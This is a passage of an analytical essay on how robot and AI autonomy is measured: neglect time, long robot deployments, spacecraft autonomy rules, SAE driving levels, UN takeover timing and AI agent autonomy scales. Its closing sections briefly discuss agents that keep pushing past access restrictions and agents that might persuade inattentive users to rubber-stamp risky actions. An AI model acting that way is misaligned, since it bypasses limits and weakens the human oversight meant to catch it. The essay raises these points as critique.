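The threshold is also based on performance, not harm. Olsen and Wood note that their simulated robots never crashed, fell into holes or ran into each other, as real ones do. A robot that stops at the top of a staircase and one that drives down it stop making progress at the same moment, so they can have the same neglect time. Two robots with equal neglect times can also perform very differently before they reach the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, one might work at full capacity for nine minutes and then stop, while the other declines steadily from 100% to 50% over the same period, averaging 75%. For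 this reason, Crandall and Cummings recommend reporting average performance during neglect.

### A definition without neglect time

Goodrich returned to the question with Adams and Scheutz in *Autonomy Reconsidered* (2021), which doesn't use neglect time. The paper separates what a robot can achieve (its success potential) from how reliably it succeeds without help (its fulfillment). In an example of fulfillment, a simulated robot had to cross a grid with narrow passages. When its moves went in the intended direction 40% of the time and it had 40 steps, none of 50 runs reached the goal, so its fulfillment was 0. All 50 runs succeeded, giving a fulfillment of 1, when its moves went as intended 90% of the time, it had 60 steps, and it gave more weight to distant rewards.

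This definition includes a deadline, so slowing a robot down no longer makes it look more autonomous. A robot that always crosses a field in 15 minutes has a fulfillment of 1 if the deadline is 20 minutes. At half speed it would need 30 minutes, and its fulfillment would be 0, even though its neglect time might have doubled.

However, the definition can't rank every pair of robots. One robot is more autonomous than another only if it succeeds in every case where the other does, and in at least one more. Goodrich and colleagues ran three control programs through 50 trials on a difficult grid. The weakest reached the goal only twice, but one success came in a trial where both others failed, so neither counts as more autonomous than it. This seems too strict for a buyer, who would want the robot that nearly always works.

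The 2021 paper also drops the assumption that robots work independently. In simulated swarms without obstacles, a larger share of the robots reached the goal as the swarm grew, because robots could tell each other where the goal was. With one obstacle for every five robots, an average of 20% of the robots reached the goal in a swarm of 50, but only a few percent did in a swarm of 200, because the obstacles split the swarm into groups that couldn't communicate. Adding robots can therefore make a team perform worse even when no operator is short of time.

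Human help still has a downside in this account, since a person who supports a robot may fail at other tasks. But fulfillment has no unit of time, so it can't replace neglect time for planning an operator's day. If a robot has a fulfillment of 0.95 on a 20-minute job, its operator can expect about one failure in 20 runs, but doesn't know whether to check on it after two minutes or nineteen.

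## Robots left running for days and weeks, 2010 to 2026

The students who tested neglect time for Crandall and colleagues never had to ignore a robot for more than a minute. Around 2010, other roboticists began leaving robots to run in buildings in everyday use, first for hours and then for weeks, and recording what stopped them. They reported observed run times, which depend heavily on what kinds of human intervention they counted as ending a run.

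### A marathon in an office

Willow Garage, a robotics company in California, had its PR2 robot drive the length of a marathon, 26.2 miles, around its own offices. Pi Robot, a hobbyist's blog, dates the run to May 2009. Marder-Eppstein, Berger and colleagues (2010), in *The Office Marathon*, report that the robot finished in about 30 hours "without human intervention." Nobody had rearranged the furniture for it, and people often crowded around it or cornered it on purpose. When the PR2 could find no route, it erased distant obstacles from its map and turned on the spot to look again. If that failed, it erased nearer ones and turned again, and if it still found no route, it gave up on that destination.

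However, the PR2 could not plug itself in. When its battery ran low, it drove to a charging station and emailed a request for someone to connect it, then emailed again when it was ready to leave. Marder-Eppstein and colleagues did not count this help as intervention, although without it the run would have ended when the battery first ran out. The 30 hours probably exclude most of the charging time, since driving 26.2 miles at the reported average speed of 0.4 meters per second takes just over 29 hours.

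The robot had no way to ask for help when it was stuck. The researchers tried to detect this from the movement of its wheels, but got too many false alarms.

### Robots that ask passers-by for help

Manuela Veloso's group at Carnegie Mellon University designed its CoBot robots to ask for help. A CoBot has no arms, so it can't press an elevator button or pick up a package. Veloso told MIT Technology Review that she had decided the robots needed an "asking for help" mode to be fully autonomous. That is nearly a contradiction under the definition of intervention used so far, but in practice a robot that can detect when it needs help doesn't need anyone to watch it.

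*Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2012) describes two weeks in which one CoBot was available for two hours every weekday. The robot completed 140 tasks, such as delivering messages and carrying objects between rooms, in 9 hours and 13 minutes. That time included 62 minutes waiting for help with elevators, 78 minutes waiting for the people involved in its tasks, and 36 minutes waiting for someone to get out of its way. The first two waits, both for help, took up a quarter of the robot's time, or one minute per task. Helping probably took people much less time, since many of them were taking the elevator anyway.

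After five minutes without help, the robot emailed the research group. If nobody pressed the button to confirm the end of a task, it marked the task as complete and left. Some of the 140 completed tasks may therefore have been messages or visits that nobody noticed.

The group then set out to have its robots drive 1,000 km. Biswas and Veloso (2016), in *The 1,000-km Challenge*, report that four CoBots covered 1,006.1 km in 1,279.5 hours between 2011 and 2014, over 3,199 deployments. To measure how reliable the robots' estimates of their own positions were, the researchers counted how often an operator had to correct them. Operators did not have to make any corrections in 3,003 deployments, or 94%.

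That percentage overstates the robots' autonomy, because the average deployment lasted only 24 minutes. The other 196 deployments needed 222 corrections, or one for every 5.8 hours of running across all deployments. If corrections were needed at a constant rate, a robot would have a 93% chance of running for 24 minutes without one, but only a 25% chance of getting through an eight-hour day. On floors with enough data for a comparison, a new method of estimating position raised the average distance between corrections from 4.79 km to 8.13 km.

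More than 80% of the corrections came within the first half-kilometer. Biswas and Veloso attribute this largely to operators entering the wrong starting position. Their explanation may be right, but the average deployment covered only 0.31 km, so much of the driving probably fell within the first half-kilometer.

The 222 corrections exclude help with elevators and the occasions when a robot emailed its developers. In one case, someone had blocked a corridor with cardboard boxes, and the robot stopped and sent an email. The developers then made the robots drive more slowly past the office there to reduce the noise.

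### STRANDS: 104 days in security and care

The European research project STRANDS aimed for much longer runs. In *The STRANDS Project* (2016), Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues consider an indoor service robot's operation long-term only if it lasts at least several weeks. The standard differs for other robots, such as wave gliders, which monitor the ocean surface and routinely work for months. *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (2018), a survey covering space, sea, air, roads and buildings, groups deployments by whether they last days, months or years.

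The wheeled STRANDS robots could run for 12 hours on a charge and dock with a charging station by themselves. In two deployments with the security company G4S, a robot patrolled offices, checking for fire doors left open and looking for unusual movements. In two others, at a large care home in Vienna, a robot guided visitors, showed residents the menu and the news, and accompanied walking therapy.

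Hawes and colleagues used two measures. Total system lifetime is how long the system stays available for autonomous operation. The clock goes back to zero if the robot has a failure it can't recover from, or if it needs expert help that it did not request, meaning something a user on site could not easily do. Autonomy percentage is

A% = 100 × (time spent on tasks)/(time allowed for autonomous operation)

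The time allowed was typically office hours, while the lifetime clock also ran at night.

| | Care 2014 | Security 2014 | Care 2015 | Security 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest lifetime | 7 days 3 h | 6 days 19 h | 15 days 6 h | 28 days |
| Total lifetime of all runs | 20 days 19 h | 21 days | 27 days 8 h | 35 days 3 h |
| Number of runs | 18 | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| Autonomy percentage | 38.8% | 18.3% | 53.5% | 51.1% |
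| Tasks completed | 1,985 | 963 | 865 | 4,631 |
| Distance | 27.9 km | 20.6 km | 23.4 km | 44.3 km |

The robots ran for a total of 104 days and covered 116 km. In 2014, most runs ended because the project's early software crashed or froze. The researchers made the software more robust, for example by making it restart crashed components automatically, and the seven runs of 2015 lasted nearly nine days on average. Two of the seven ended because of bugs in the project's software, four because of other software or hardware faults, and one because a decorator switched the robot off. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands.

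A run could continue despite a great deal of human help. If something pressed a robot's bumper, a safety cut-off stopped the motors, and the robot asked people nearby, by voice and on its screen, to push it free. In 2015 the robots recovered from a pressed bumper 177 times, or once every eight and a half hours of system lifetime, nights included. Counting each push as an intervention would cut the average run that year from nearly nine days to about eight hours.

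The robots also recovered 707 times after failing to find a path, by waiting and trying again, backing up the way they had come, or asking for help. Driving the motors harder to get free of a carpet worked only 16 times out of 263. Hawes and colleagues count a recovery as successful if no new failure follows within a minute or a meter. They point out that any of these failures could have ended a run.

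There is a reasonable case for not counting the pushes, since a receptionist can push a robot away from a chair, whereas repairing its software may require an engineer to travel from another city. A run of 28 days is therefore a useful indication of how often the project had to send an expert, but it would mislead a care home that wanted to know how often its staff would have to interrupt their work.

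Lifetime and autonomy percentage are not much use without each other. As Hawes and colleagues point out, a robot can easily achieve a long lifetime by doing nothing. If the robot in the 28-day run was allowed to work for eight hours on each of 20 weekdays, and spent 51% of that time on tasks, it worked for about 82 of the 672 hours. The robot in the first security deployment ran for almost a week at its longest, but was busy for less than a fifth of the time it was allowed to work. Conversely, a robot that worked all day but needed an engineer every hour could have an autonomy percentage near 100 and a lifetime of an hour.

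Even together, the two measures do not show how much work a robot does or how well it does it. The 2015 deployments had similar autonomy percentages, but the security robot completed more than five times as many tasks as the other robot, mainly because checking a door is quick, while serving information can take tens of minutes. Slowing a robot down raises its autonomy percentage, just as it raises its neglect time.

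The choice of measure also determines which project looks better. Hawes and colleagues report that STRANDS runs averaged 58 hours, against 23 minutes for the CoBots, which couldn't charge themselves. But the CoBots drove almost nine times as far in about half the total hours. Hawes and colleagues acknowledge that the two projects had different targets.

Long runs were a goal of STRANDS partly because they give a robot more to learn from. The security robot learned to use the first fifth of a person's path to predict where they were walking. Its score on a standard accuracy measure, which has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.29 with one week of data to 0.53 with five.

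Another team used the same two measures for a service robot called Sobi. *Sobi* (2021) reports a 16-day deployment with an autonomy percentage of 69%, based on an eight-hour working day. Supervisors had to step in four times without being asked, and the robot requested remote access nine times. Only the unrequested interventions count against total system lifetime, and they averaged one every four days. With the requests included, interventions averaged one about every 30 hours.

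For care homes, *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends logging errors, such as missed dockings and network dropouts, and recovery times from the start. With such a log, readers could apply their own definition of an intervention.

### Spacecraft that must manage without contact

All these figures record what a robot did. Spacecraft designers work from a requirement instead, because nobody can reach a probe near Mars to help it. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which brings together space agencies and industry associations, publishes the relevant standard, *Space segment operability* (2025). It defines on-board autonomy as the ability to manage normal or emergency operations without intervention from the ground "for a given period of time."

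The standard lets each mission set the length of that period. The craft must operate normally and store the data it collects for at least that long without contact, even if certain faults occur. For deep-space missions, the period is typically 10 days plus the longest solar conjunction, when the Sun interferes with radio contact.

A spacecraft must also be able to survive in "safe mode" for a set number of days after a fault too serious for it to fix. For deep-space missions, ECSS again recommends at least the length of the longest conjunction plus 10 days. Safe mode must bring the craft to a stable, safe condition from any starting point and keep it able to communicate with Earth. Only ground controllers can start the return to normal work. If the craft can't reach safe mode, for instance because a solar flare has disrupted the sensors it uses to find its orientation, it enters a more basic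 survival mode, in which contact may be intermittent.

ECSS also gives ground operators time to react. Each mission sets a minimum response time in hours, and the spacecraft may never depend on a faster response from the ground. If no command arrives for a set time, the spacecraft starts a recovery procedure.

The number of days is based on how long people might be out of reach, not on how long any craft has run. A record of past runs could hardly replace it. The 28-day STRANDS run was the only one of 43 to last longer than 24 days, so it does not show that the robot could reliably repeat it. By the rule of three, it would take about 1,400 days to show through failure-free running alone that a craft has a 95% chance of getting through 24 days. ECSS instead specifies what the craft must do when something fails, which engineers can test by causing failures on purpose. It separately grades how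 much of the mission the craft plans for itself, on four levels from real-time ground control to replanning around goals. A craft on the lowest level could still survive for weeks in safe mode.

### Humanoid robots on shift in 2026

In May 2026, the humanoid robot maker Figure AI livestreamed its robots sorting packages. It had planned to stop after eight hours. Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026) reports the company's count of roughly 249,560 packages in 200 hours, or one every 2.9 seconds. OODA Loop reported 88,000 packages after about 72 hours, which is nearly the same pace.

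Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* (2026) describes the first 81 hours as free of human intervention, on the grounds that nobody operated the robots remotely. But no single robot worked all that time. According to Particle.news' *Figure AI Pushes Humanoid Robots to 40+ Hours in Livestreamed Warehouse Test*, robots that detected a problem walked off for maintenance, and others took over. If three robots took equal turns at one conveyor belt, each worked about 67 of the 200 hours. If people did the maintenance, they kept the run going, as did the staff who plugged in the PR2.

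The run is still impressive because the robots handled the changeovers as well as the sorting, but it is weaker as evidence of reliability. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* places the run at the company's own headquarters and quotes its chief executive, Brett Adcock, as claiming "zero failures" in the first 30,000 packages. If true, that would mean an error rate below about one in 10,000. But Particle.news' *Figure AI Says Helix-02 Humanoids Pass 24-Hour Fully Autonomous Run* reports that the robots' control software resets itself when it gets stuck, so the error rate depends on whether a reset counts as a failure.

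A completed shift can also include many failures. Maxam (2026), in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*, reports that the robots sorted parts for eight hours and that their success rate had risen from 90.2% in March to 98% by July. If a robot handled one part a minute, its failures would fall from about 47 per shift to about 10. If a worker has to fix each of those 10, the robot needs help about every 48 minutes, even though it works the whole shift.

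The World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing have a much stricter rule on human help. Tao (2026) explains in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* that if a person intervenes at any point in the household event, the whole run counts as remote control and its weighting falls to 0.5. A robot that earned 280 of the 300 points but needed help once would score 140, behind an unaided robot that earned 150. STRANDS would have kept counting the first robot's run time if it had asked a bystander for that help.

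Records like these also go out of date quickly. In *F.02 Decommission* (2026), Figure AI announced that it was retiring the model it had first deployed at BMW, because it was no longer worth maintaining alongside the growing fleet of its successor.

### Familiar places and unfamiliar situations

Indoor robots often run for a long time because their designers keep them away from difficult situations. The STRANDS robots followed routes that researchers had marked out by hand, with no-go zones around known trouble spots, and learned to avoid places where they had failed before. The CoBots stopped and waited for people to move instead of going around them, and followed their routes so exactly that they wore tracks in the carpet. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the length of a run depends partly on where the robot is allowed to go, just as the lawn mower's score depended partly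 on its garden.

Some hazards may never come up during a long run. Marder-Eppstein and colleagues warned that the PR2 was liable to hit long, low obstacles because its software could mistake them for the floor. The robot also drove through areas with up to a quarter of the space in front of it unseen, because waiting for a complete view would have made it too slow. In 15 separate trials on real obstacle courses, it scraped the foot of a tripod once. It covered the marathon's 26.2 miles without incident, but that run would not have revealed the problem with long, low obstacles if the office had none on the floor.

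Like neglect time, run time does not measure how serious a failure is. The STRANDS robots logged 325 bumper failures in 2015, including repeated attempts to get free. A bumper pressed against a frail resident would be counted the same way as one pressed against a chair, and neither would end the run if someone pushed the robot away.

TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports that in November 2026, six robots from the Chinese company AgiBot completed 1,730 tasks in a working shop in Shanghai, including 683 greetings and 147 coffees. People tested the robots by putting obstacles in their way and shaking a container while a robot tried to pick up food. According to TechSpot, the report of the event doesn't specify whether the robots needed charging breaks or human help.

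Four of the six robots passed the assessment. The fifth was too slow at checking and restocking shelves. The sixth, a cleaning robot, came across a full trash can during the night, left its route and went out of the shop. It was still running, so its run time would have kept increasing while it was outside.

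## Levels for automated driving and for software agents, 2013 to 2026

The cleaning robot in Shanghai kept running after it left the shop, but it was probably outside the conditions its makers designed it for. In automated driving, engineers call such conditions the operational design domain, which can include types of road, weather, speeds and times of day. The domain helps determine a driving system's level on the best-known scale of automation, which carmakers and regulators use and which runs from 0 to 5.

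Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute published the first version of the scale, with five levels, in a 2013 study of the legal consequences of automated driving. SAE International, an association of engineers that writes vehicle standards, largely adopted these levels in January 2014 and added a sixth. Its standard is usually called J3016. The current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), written jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The German standards body DIN lists a successor with the same title, begun in August 2023 and still a draft.

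### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

J3016 covers what a driver does from moment to moment, such as steering, braking, watching the road and signaling. It leaves out the choice of destination and route. An engineer can find the level of a driving feature by asking up to five questions in order:

1. Does it steer or control the speed on a sustained basis? If not, it is at Level 0.
2. Does it do both at once? If not, it is at Level 1.
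3. Does it also watch the road and respond to whatever happens there? If not, it is at Level 2.
4. Is it also the fallback, able to bring the car to a safe stop when it can't go on? If not, it is at Level 3.
5. Does it work only in a limited domain? If so, it is at Level 4. If it works wherever an ordinary driver could drive, it is at Level 5.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Domain |
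|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person ready to drive | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front is Level 1. If the car also steers itself along the highway while the driver watches, it is Level 2. A feature that drives by itself in traffic jams but returns control to the driver when the traffic clears is Level 3, and a driverless taxi that serves one city center is Level 4.

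### No level contains a duration

SAE International defines "sustained" driving without reference to time. A system's driving is sustained if it continues both between and across external events, such as other vehicles, lane markings and traffic signs. Conventional cruise control can hold a car at the same speed for three hours on an empty road and still be Level 0, because it doesn't respond to anything outside the car.

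A car that travels 500 miles without its driver touching the wheel is still at Level 2 if the driver had to watch the road the whole way in case the system missed something. Passengers on a Level 4 shuttle between two airport terminals can sleep, even if each trip lasts only ten minutes. SAE International notes that shuttles on enclosed tracks have worked at Level 4 for decades, and it considers a Level 3 system for open roads and bad weather much harder to build.

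Levels also differ from run times in how they treat rare events. A feature that can pull over by itself in most situations but sometimes relies on the driver is at Level 3, and SAE International rejects descriptions such as "partial Level 4" or "Level 3.5." A car that needs its driver once in 100,000 miles is therefore at Level 3, while a car that never needs a driver for safety but parks itself and gives up every 10 miles is at Level 4. The Level 3 car goes 10,000 times as far between interruptions and is more likely to finish a trip, but its driver has to stay awake.

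According to SAE International, no set of tests can conclusively identify a feature's level, so a log of its runs can't either. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it intends the feature to do. A prototype for a Level 4 taxi is therefore at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it and takes over when necessary. The number of times the driver takes over is a separate statistic, called the disengagement count.

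The levels affect how long a person can look away. At Level 2, the driver can only glance away, at the radio or the mirrors for example, as in any car. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat doesn't have to watch the road but has to notice an alert, which SAE International compares to noticing a ringing telephone without having listened for it. That person also has to notice some failures without an alert, such as a tire blowing out. At Level 4, nobody has to notice alerts or failures. The length of time matters most at Level 3, because someone who wasn't watching the road needs time to take over.

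### The seconds before a takeover

SAE International requires only that a Level 3 system continue to drive for "at least several seconds" after it alerts the person. The more exact *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Its first version limited these systems to 60 km/h.

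When such a system needs the driver back, it issues a "transition demand" and continues to drive. It must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins to stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began. It turns on its hazard lights and should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s². In a severe failure, such as a loss of power or of the brakes, the car can begin to stop immediately.

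At 130 km/h, a car travels 36.1 meters per second. If it keeps that speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at the normal limit, the distance from the demand to a standstill is

36.1 × 10 + 36.1²/(2 × 4) = 361 + 163 = 524 meters

and the whole process takes 19 seconds. At the original limit of 60 km/h, the distance would be only about 200 meters. For something the car knows about in advance, such as its exit from the highway, it must give the demand early enough to come to a standstill before it gets there. For a load that has just fallen off a truck, it can give the demand only when it detects the load. If that is 150 meters ahead, a car at 130 km/h would reach it in about 4 seconds. The system therefore has to do its own emergency braking, and the 10 seconds are not a period in which the driver has to rescue the car from every danger.

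The regulation also limits how long the driver can be unavailable before the car responds. The car must check for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it doesn't detect at least two kinds of sign within 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and if that has no effect within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. A driver who fell asleep just after the last signs could therefore travel for 55 seconds before the car started to stop, or longer if the manufacturer allowed more than the minimum 10 seconds after the demand.

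These limits on permitted run time depend on the driver's behavior, not on how well the car drives. The car might drive itself for two hours without a takeover, as long as the driver kept blinking and moving.

Whether 10 seconds is enough depends on the driver and the situation. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. On average, drivers took over faster when the situation was more urgent, when they heard or felt the alert instead of only seeing it, and when they were not holding a device or looking away from the road. Age had no consistent effect. The UN regulation requires the car to shut off films and other entertainment on its own screens as soon as the take-over demand begins, but leaves handheld phones to national traffic law.

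Averages can also be misleading here. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the analysis used the mean time from each experiment, so some individuals could have taken much longer. They note that collisions come from these outliers. If one driver in a hundred needed more than 10 seconds, and a country's cars made 100,000 transition demands a day, cars would begin to stop in traffic 1,000 times a day, however quick the average driver was.

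Drivers also seem to take longer to take over when they have more time available. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) cites the 129-study analysis for this finding and adds that these drivers take over better. Martens and Zhang, who worked on that analysis, say that it investigated the time of takeovers and not their quality, so the claim about quality needs other support. If drivers do take longer when they have more time, an average of four seconds in an experiment with a seven-second deadline doesn't mean that they need four seconds, because with a later deadline they might have taken six.

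People who had already been through a takeover in the same experiment were also faster the next time. A participant who takes over five times in an hour may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly an owner would respond if the car last needed help six months ago. Unlike Bainbridge's plant operators, the owner also wouldn't know in advance when to take over. If the benefit of practice fades, drivers will respond more slowly when their cars rarely need them, and a longer observed run time would make each remaining takeover more dangerous.

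### Roles or ratings

The Defense Science Board argued against levels two years before J3016 appeared. It was thinking of military aircraft, but two of its objections also apply to cars. The first is that a mission has no single level, and the second is that treating levels as milestones leads developers to neglect the people who work with the machine.

SAE International's text is relevant to the board's first point, though it was not written as a reply. A level applies to a feature while it is switched on, not to a vehicle or a trip. The same car can have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and a Level 4 feature that parks it while the owner goes shopping. This works well enough for engineers, but an advertisement for "a Level 3 car" leaves out when and where the car is at Level 3. SAE International says an accurate description needs the domain as well as the level.

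SAE International says its driving automation levels assign roles and do not rank systems by merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. The levels also do not rate safety. If a feature described as Level 4 sometimes relies on a remote person as its fallback, it is correctly classified as Level 3, but that classification does not show that it is unsafe.

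The reply about safety is sound, because knowing who has to stop a car doesn't tell you how well they will do it. A Level 2 car with an attentive driver could easily have fewer crashes per mile than a badly made Level 4 car. The reply about ranking is less convincing, because SAE International's scheme gives managers reason to see the levels as milestones. SAE numbered the levels, called the top two "high" and "full" automation, and says its changes to the German scheme allow "a step-wise progression through the levels." Each level from 1 to 5 also requires at least as much of the system as the level below it.

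The standard's history also gives some support to the board's complaint about neglecting people. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), which SAE International published for the standard's tenth anniversary, recounts that J3016 began as a common vocabulary for technical learning and only over time expanded to recognize the human roles.

Those roles are still the ones the manufacturer expects people to play. If the person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car falls asleep, SAE International still counts that person as the fallback, and the feature stays at Level 3. Similarly, at Level 2, the United Nations rule for driver-assistance systems leaves responsibility with the driver, whether or not the driver is paying attention. A level is therefore a good guide to who should have been watching, which is useful after a crash, but it isn't evidence that the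 person was watching.

### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

SAE International avoids the word "autonomous," partly because even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands. Researchers who study AI agents are less reluctant to use it, and they have borrowed the idea of levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risks of agents that companies build in-house, traces the idea from Sheridan and Verplank's work on an underwater arm through SAE's J3016 to AI.

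For its own ratings, the framework uses the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The paper starts from a robotics definition of autonomy, the ability to operate without a human operator for a "protracted period of time." It then leaves out the length of time and defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement. Each of the scale's five levels corresponds to a role for the user.

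Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a single agent, keeping its model, tools and request the same at each level. The request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At L1 the user is an operator, who plans and does the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a page. At L2 the user is a collaborator. The user and the agent edit a plan together and divide the work. For example, the agent might read reports while the user analyzes data. The user can take over the agent's part at any time.

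At L3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks the user which areas deserve a closer look. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over. At L4 the user is an approver, and the agent asks for input only when it is stuck or wants to do something consequential. It might ask for a password, or for approval of the format it has chosen for the report. At L5 the user is an observer, who can read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise influence it.

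Because the model is the same at all five levels, the example supports Feng and colleagues' main argument that autonomy is a choice developers make, not an automatic result of capability. A very capable agent is at a low level if it has to consult its user before every action. Conversely, an agent that can use only a calculator has high autonomy if, like the thermostat, it works unsupervised in the background all day.

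Like the levels for cars, Feng and colleagues' levels for agents don't specify durations, though they mention "extended" time horizons at L3 and "long" ones at L5. An L5 agent might finish the report on generative AI in six minutes, while an L3 agent with a harder question might work for two hours before it needed to consult anyone.

The safe stop is one of two parts of J3016 that were dropped when the levels were adapted to software. A Level 5 car that meets a blizzard no human could drive through has to pull over and wait. Feng and colleagues describe an L5 agent that, when it meets an obstacle, keeps trying different solutions until one works or it finds a way around. That is strange behavior to want from the least supervised agent on the scale. Persistence is harmless if the obstacle is a broken link, but the agent should stop if it is an access restriction.

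The other missing part is the operational design domain, which Feng and colleagues restore in a separate proposal for "autonomy certificates." An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. Adding a tool that could change a database would invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it. This resembles the requirement that carmakers state a domain along with a level.

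The word "user" can also mislead, because Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent. A medical agent that consults a chatbot ten times an hour could be at L3 without any human taking part. Readers therefore can't use the level to judge how much human supervision an agent gets unless they also know who or what the user is.

### Keeping autonomy apart from capability

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to determine an agent's level. The agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't reach a chosen success rate, it tries again with a user who only approves or rejects its actions, then with one who also gives feedback, and so on. The least user involvement the agent needs to reach that rate determines its level.

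This is a sensible test, but it undermines the separation of autonomy from capability. The definition concerns how much user involvement the developers designed the agent to have, while the test measures how much help the agent needs. Suppose the threshold is 70% and an agent succeeds on 55% of tasks alone, 62% with approvals and 74% with feedback, which puts it at L3. If the developer switches to a better model that succeeds on 72% of the tasks alone, the agent moves to L5, even if the product still asks its user as many questions. An easier set of tasks would have the same effect.

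An earlier proposal, *Levels of AGI* (2023) by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, makes this separation differently. It proposes a way to describe progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), it grades performance in five steps from "emerging" to "superhuman," treats generality as a second axis, and grades autonomy on a third. A system doesn't need any particular level of autonomy to get a high grade for performance, so one that only answers questions could still be rated better than every chemist in the world.

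*Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale, which includes AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert. A consultant has a substantial role but acts only when a person calls on it, and a collaborator coordinates goals and tasks with a person as an equal. Feng and colleagues use "consultant" for the user instead of the AI, so an agent at their consultant level is more autonomous than one at the consultant level of Morris and colleagues' scale.

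Morris and colleagues suggest that higher levels of autonomy become possible as capabilities improve. Feng and colleagues object to earlier frameworks that link powerful models with the higher levels, because such models are useful at every level. The two views are compatible if capability limits how much autonomy an agent can handle and its developers choose a level below that limit.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for use inside a large company, has one five-level scale for what an agent is technically able to do and another for what the company allows it to do. The capability level informs the permission level but doesn't determine it.

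### Reading the code instead of watching the agent

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) propose scoring an agent without running it. They inspect its orchestration code, the software that connects the language model to tools and people, and score it for attributes of impact and oversight. They demonstrate the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and on some applications built with it. The method costs less than testing the agent on tasks and avoids the risk that the agent will do damage during the test.

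It also makes some design choices easy to see. If a developer changes a setting so that the program no longer waits for a person before it runs a command, there is less oversight, and an inspector can find the change in the code. A capability test might give the same result as before, because the model's capability has not changed.

Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check, but point out that it doesn't capture how users and agents interact. An inspector may also learn from the code that a program stops for approval before certain actions, but not how often those actions come up. An agent might reach one every two minutes on one job and none all day on another, so the inspector could not work out from the code alone how long it runs without intervention.

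### One coding agent on four scales

These schemes describe the same system differently. Feng and colleagues place SWE-agent, an open-source agent that fixes reported software bugs, at L4, with the user as approver, along with the commercial coding agent Devin. *Separating Capability from Permission* doesn't name SWE-agent in its examples, but it puts advanced coding agents at the capability level it calls "operator" and allows them at most the fourth of its five permission levels. It allows some simpler coding tools at most the third.

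SWE-agent is harder to place on the scale of Morris and colleagues. It starts only when someone gives it a bug to fix, which fits the consultant level, but then does most of the work itself, which is closer to the expert level. Its performance would get a separate grade, which would depend on the language model the user had connected to it. An inspector using the method of Cihon and colleagues would check the code to see what the agent is allowed to change and where it has to wait for a person. Two installations of SWE-agent could get different results if their owners had set them up differently.

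Readers can learn little about the stakes from any of these descriptions. SWE-agent is at L4 whether it is fixing a hobbyist's website or the software that calculates drug doses in a hospital. The impact score from Cihon and colleagues comes closest to measuring the stakes, but code that can write to a database looks much the same whoever owns the database. The performance grade from Morris and colleagues might even mislead readers about the stakes, since people are likely to give the most important work to the highest-graded agents.

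Some researchers nevertheless treat the level itself as a sign of risk, which SAE International avoids doing for cars. The TrustX framework calls for stricter controls at higher levels. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) uses its own scale, on which each higher level needs less input from the user and less code from the developer, and argues that risk increases as people cede control. Judging risk by level is reasonable for one agent doing one job, but it is a poor way to compare different jobs, because an L5 agent that sorts holiday photos is less worrying than an L2 agent that helps run a power station.

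Even for the same job, the difference between two levels can be small. Feng and colleagues give the example of an L5 agent that can earn money on its own and an L4 agent that can do so only if its user approves. A safety test run without a user would identify only the L5 agent as dangerous, although the L4 agent could do the same after one click from its user. *Defining AI Agents* lists over-reliance as a risk even at the first level of autonomy, where people use AI only as a tool.

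An agent's level also doesn't show how closely its user supervises it. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" at L4, and about agents with bad aims that might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. Suppose two engineers each receive 60 approval requests a day from the same coding agent. One spends five minutes on each request, five hours in total, and the other spends two seconds on each, two minutes in total. The agent has the same approval step and is at L4 in both cases. To tell the engineers apart, their employer would need to record how long they took over each request and how often they refused.

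## Disengagements and remote help in self-driving cars, 2015 to 2026

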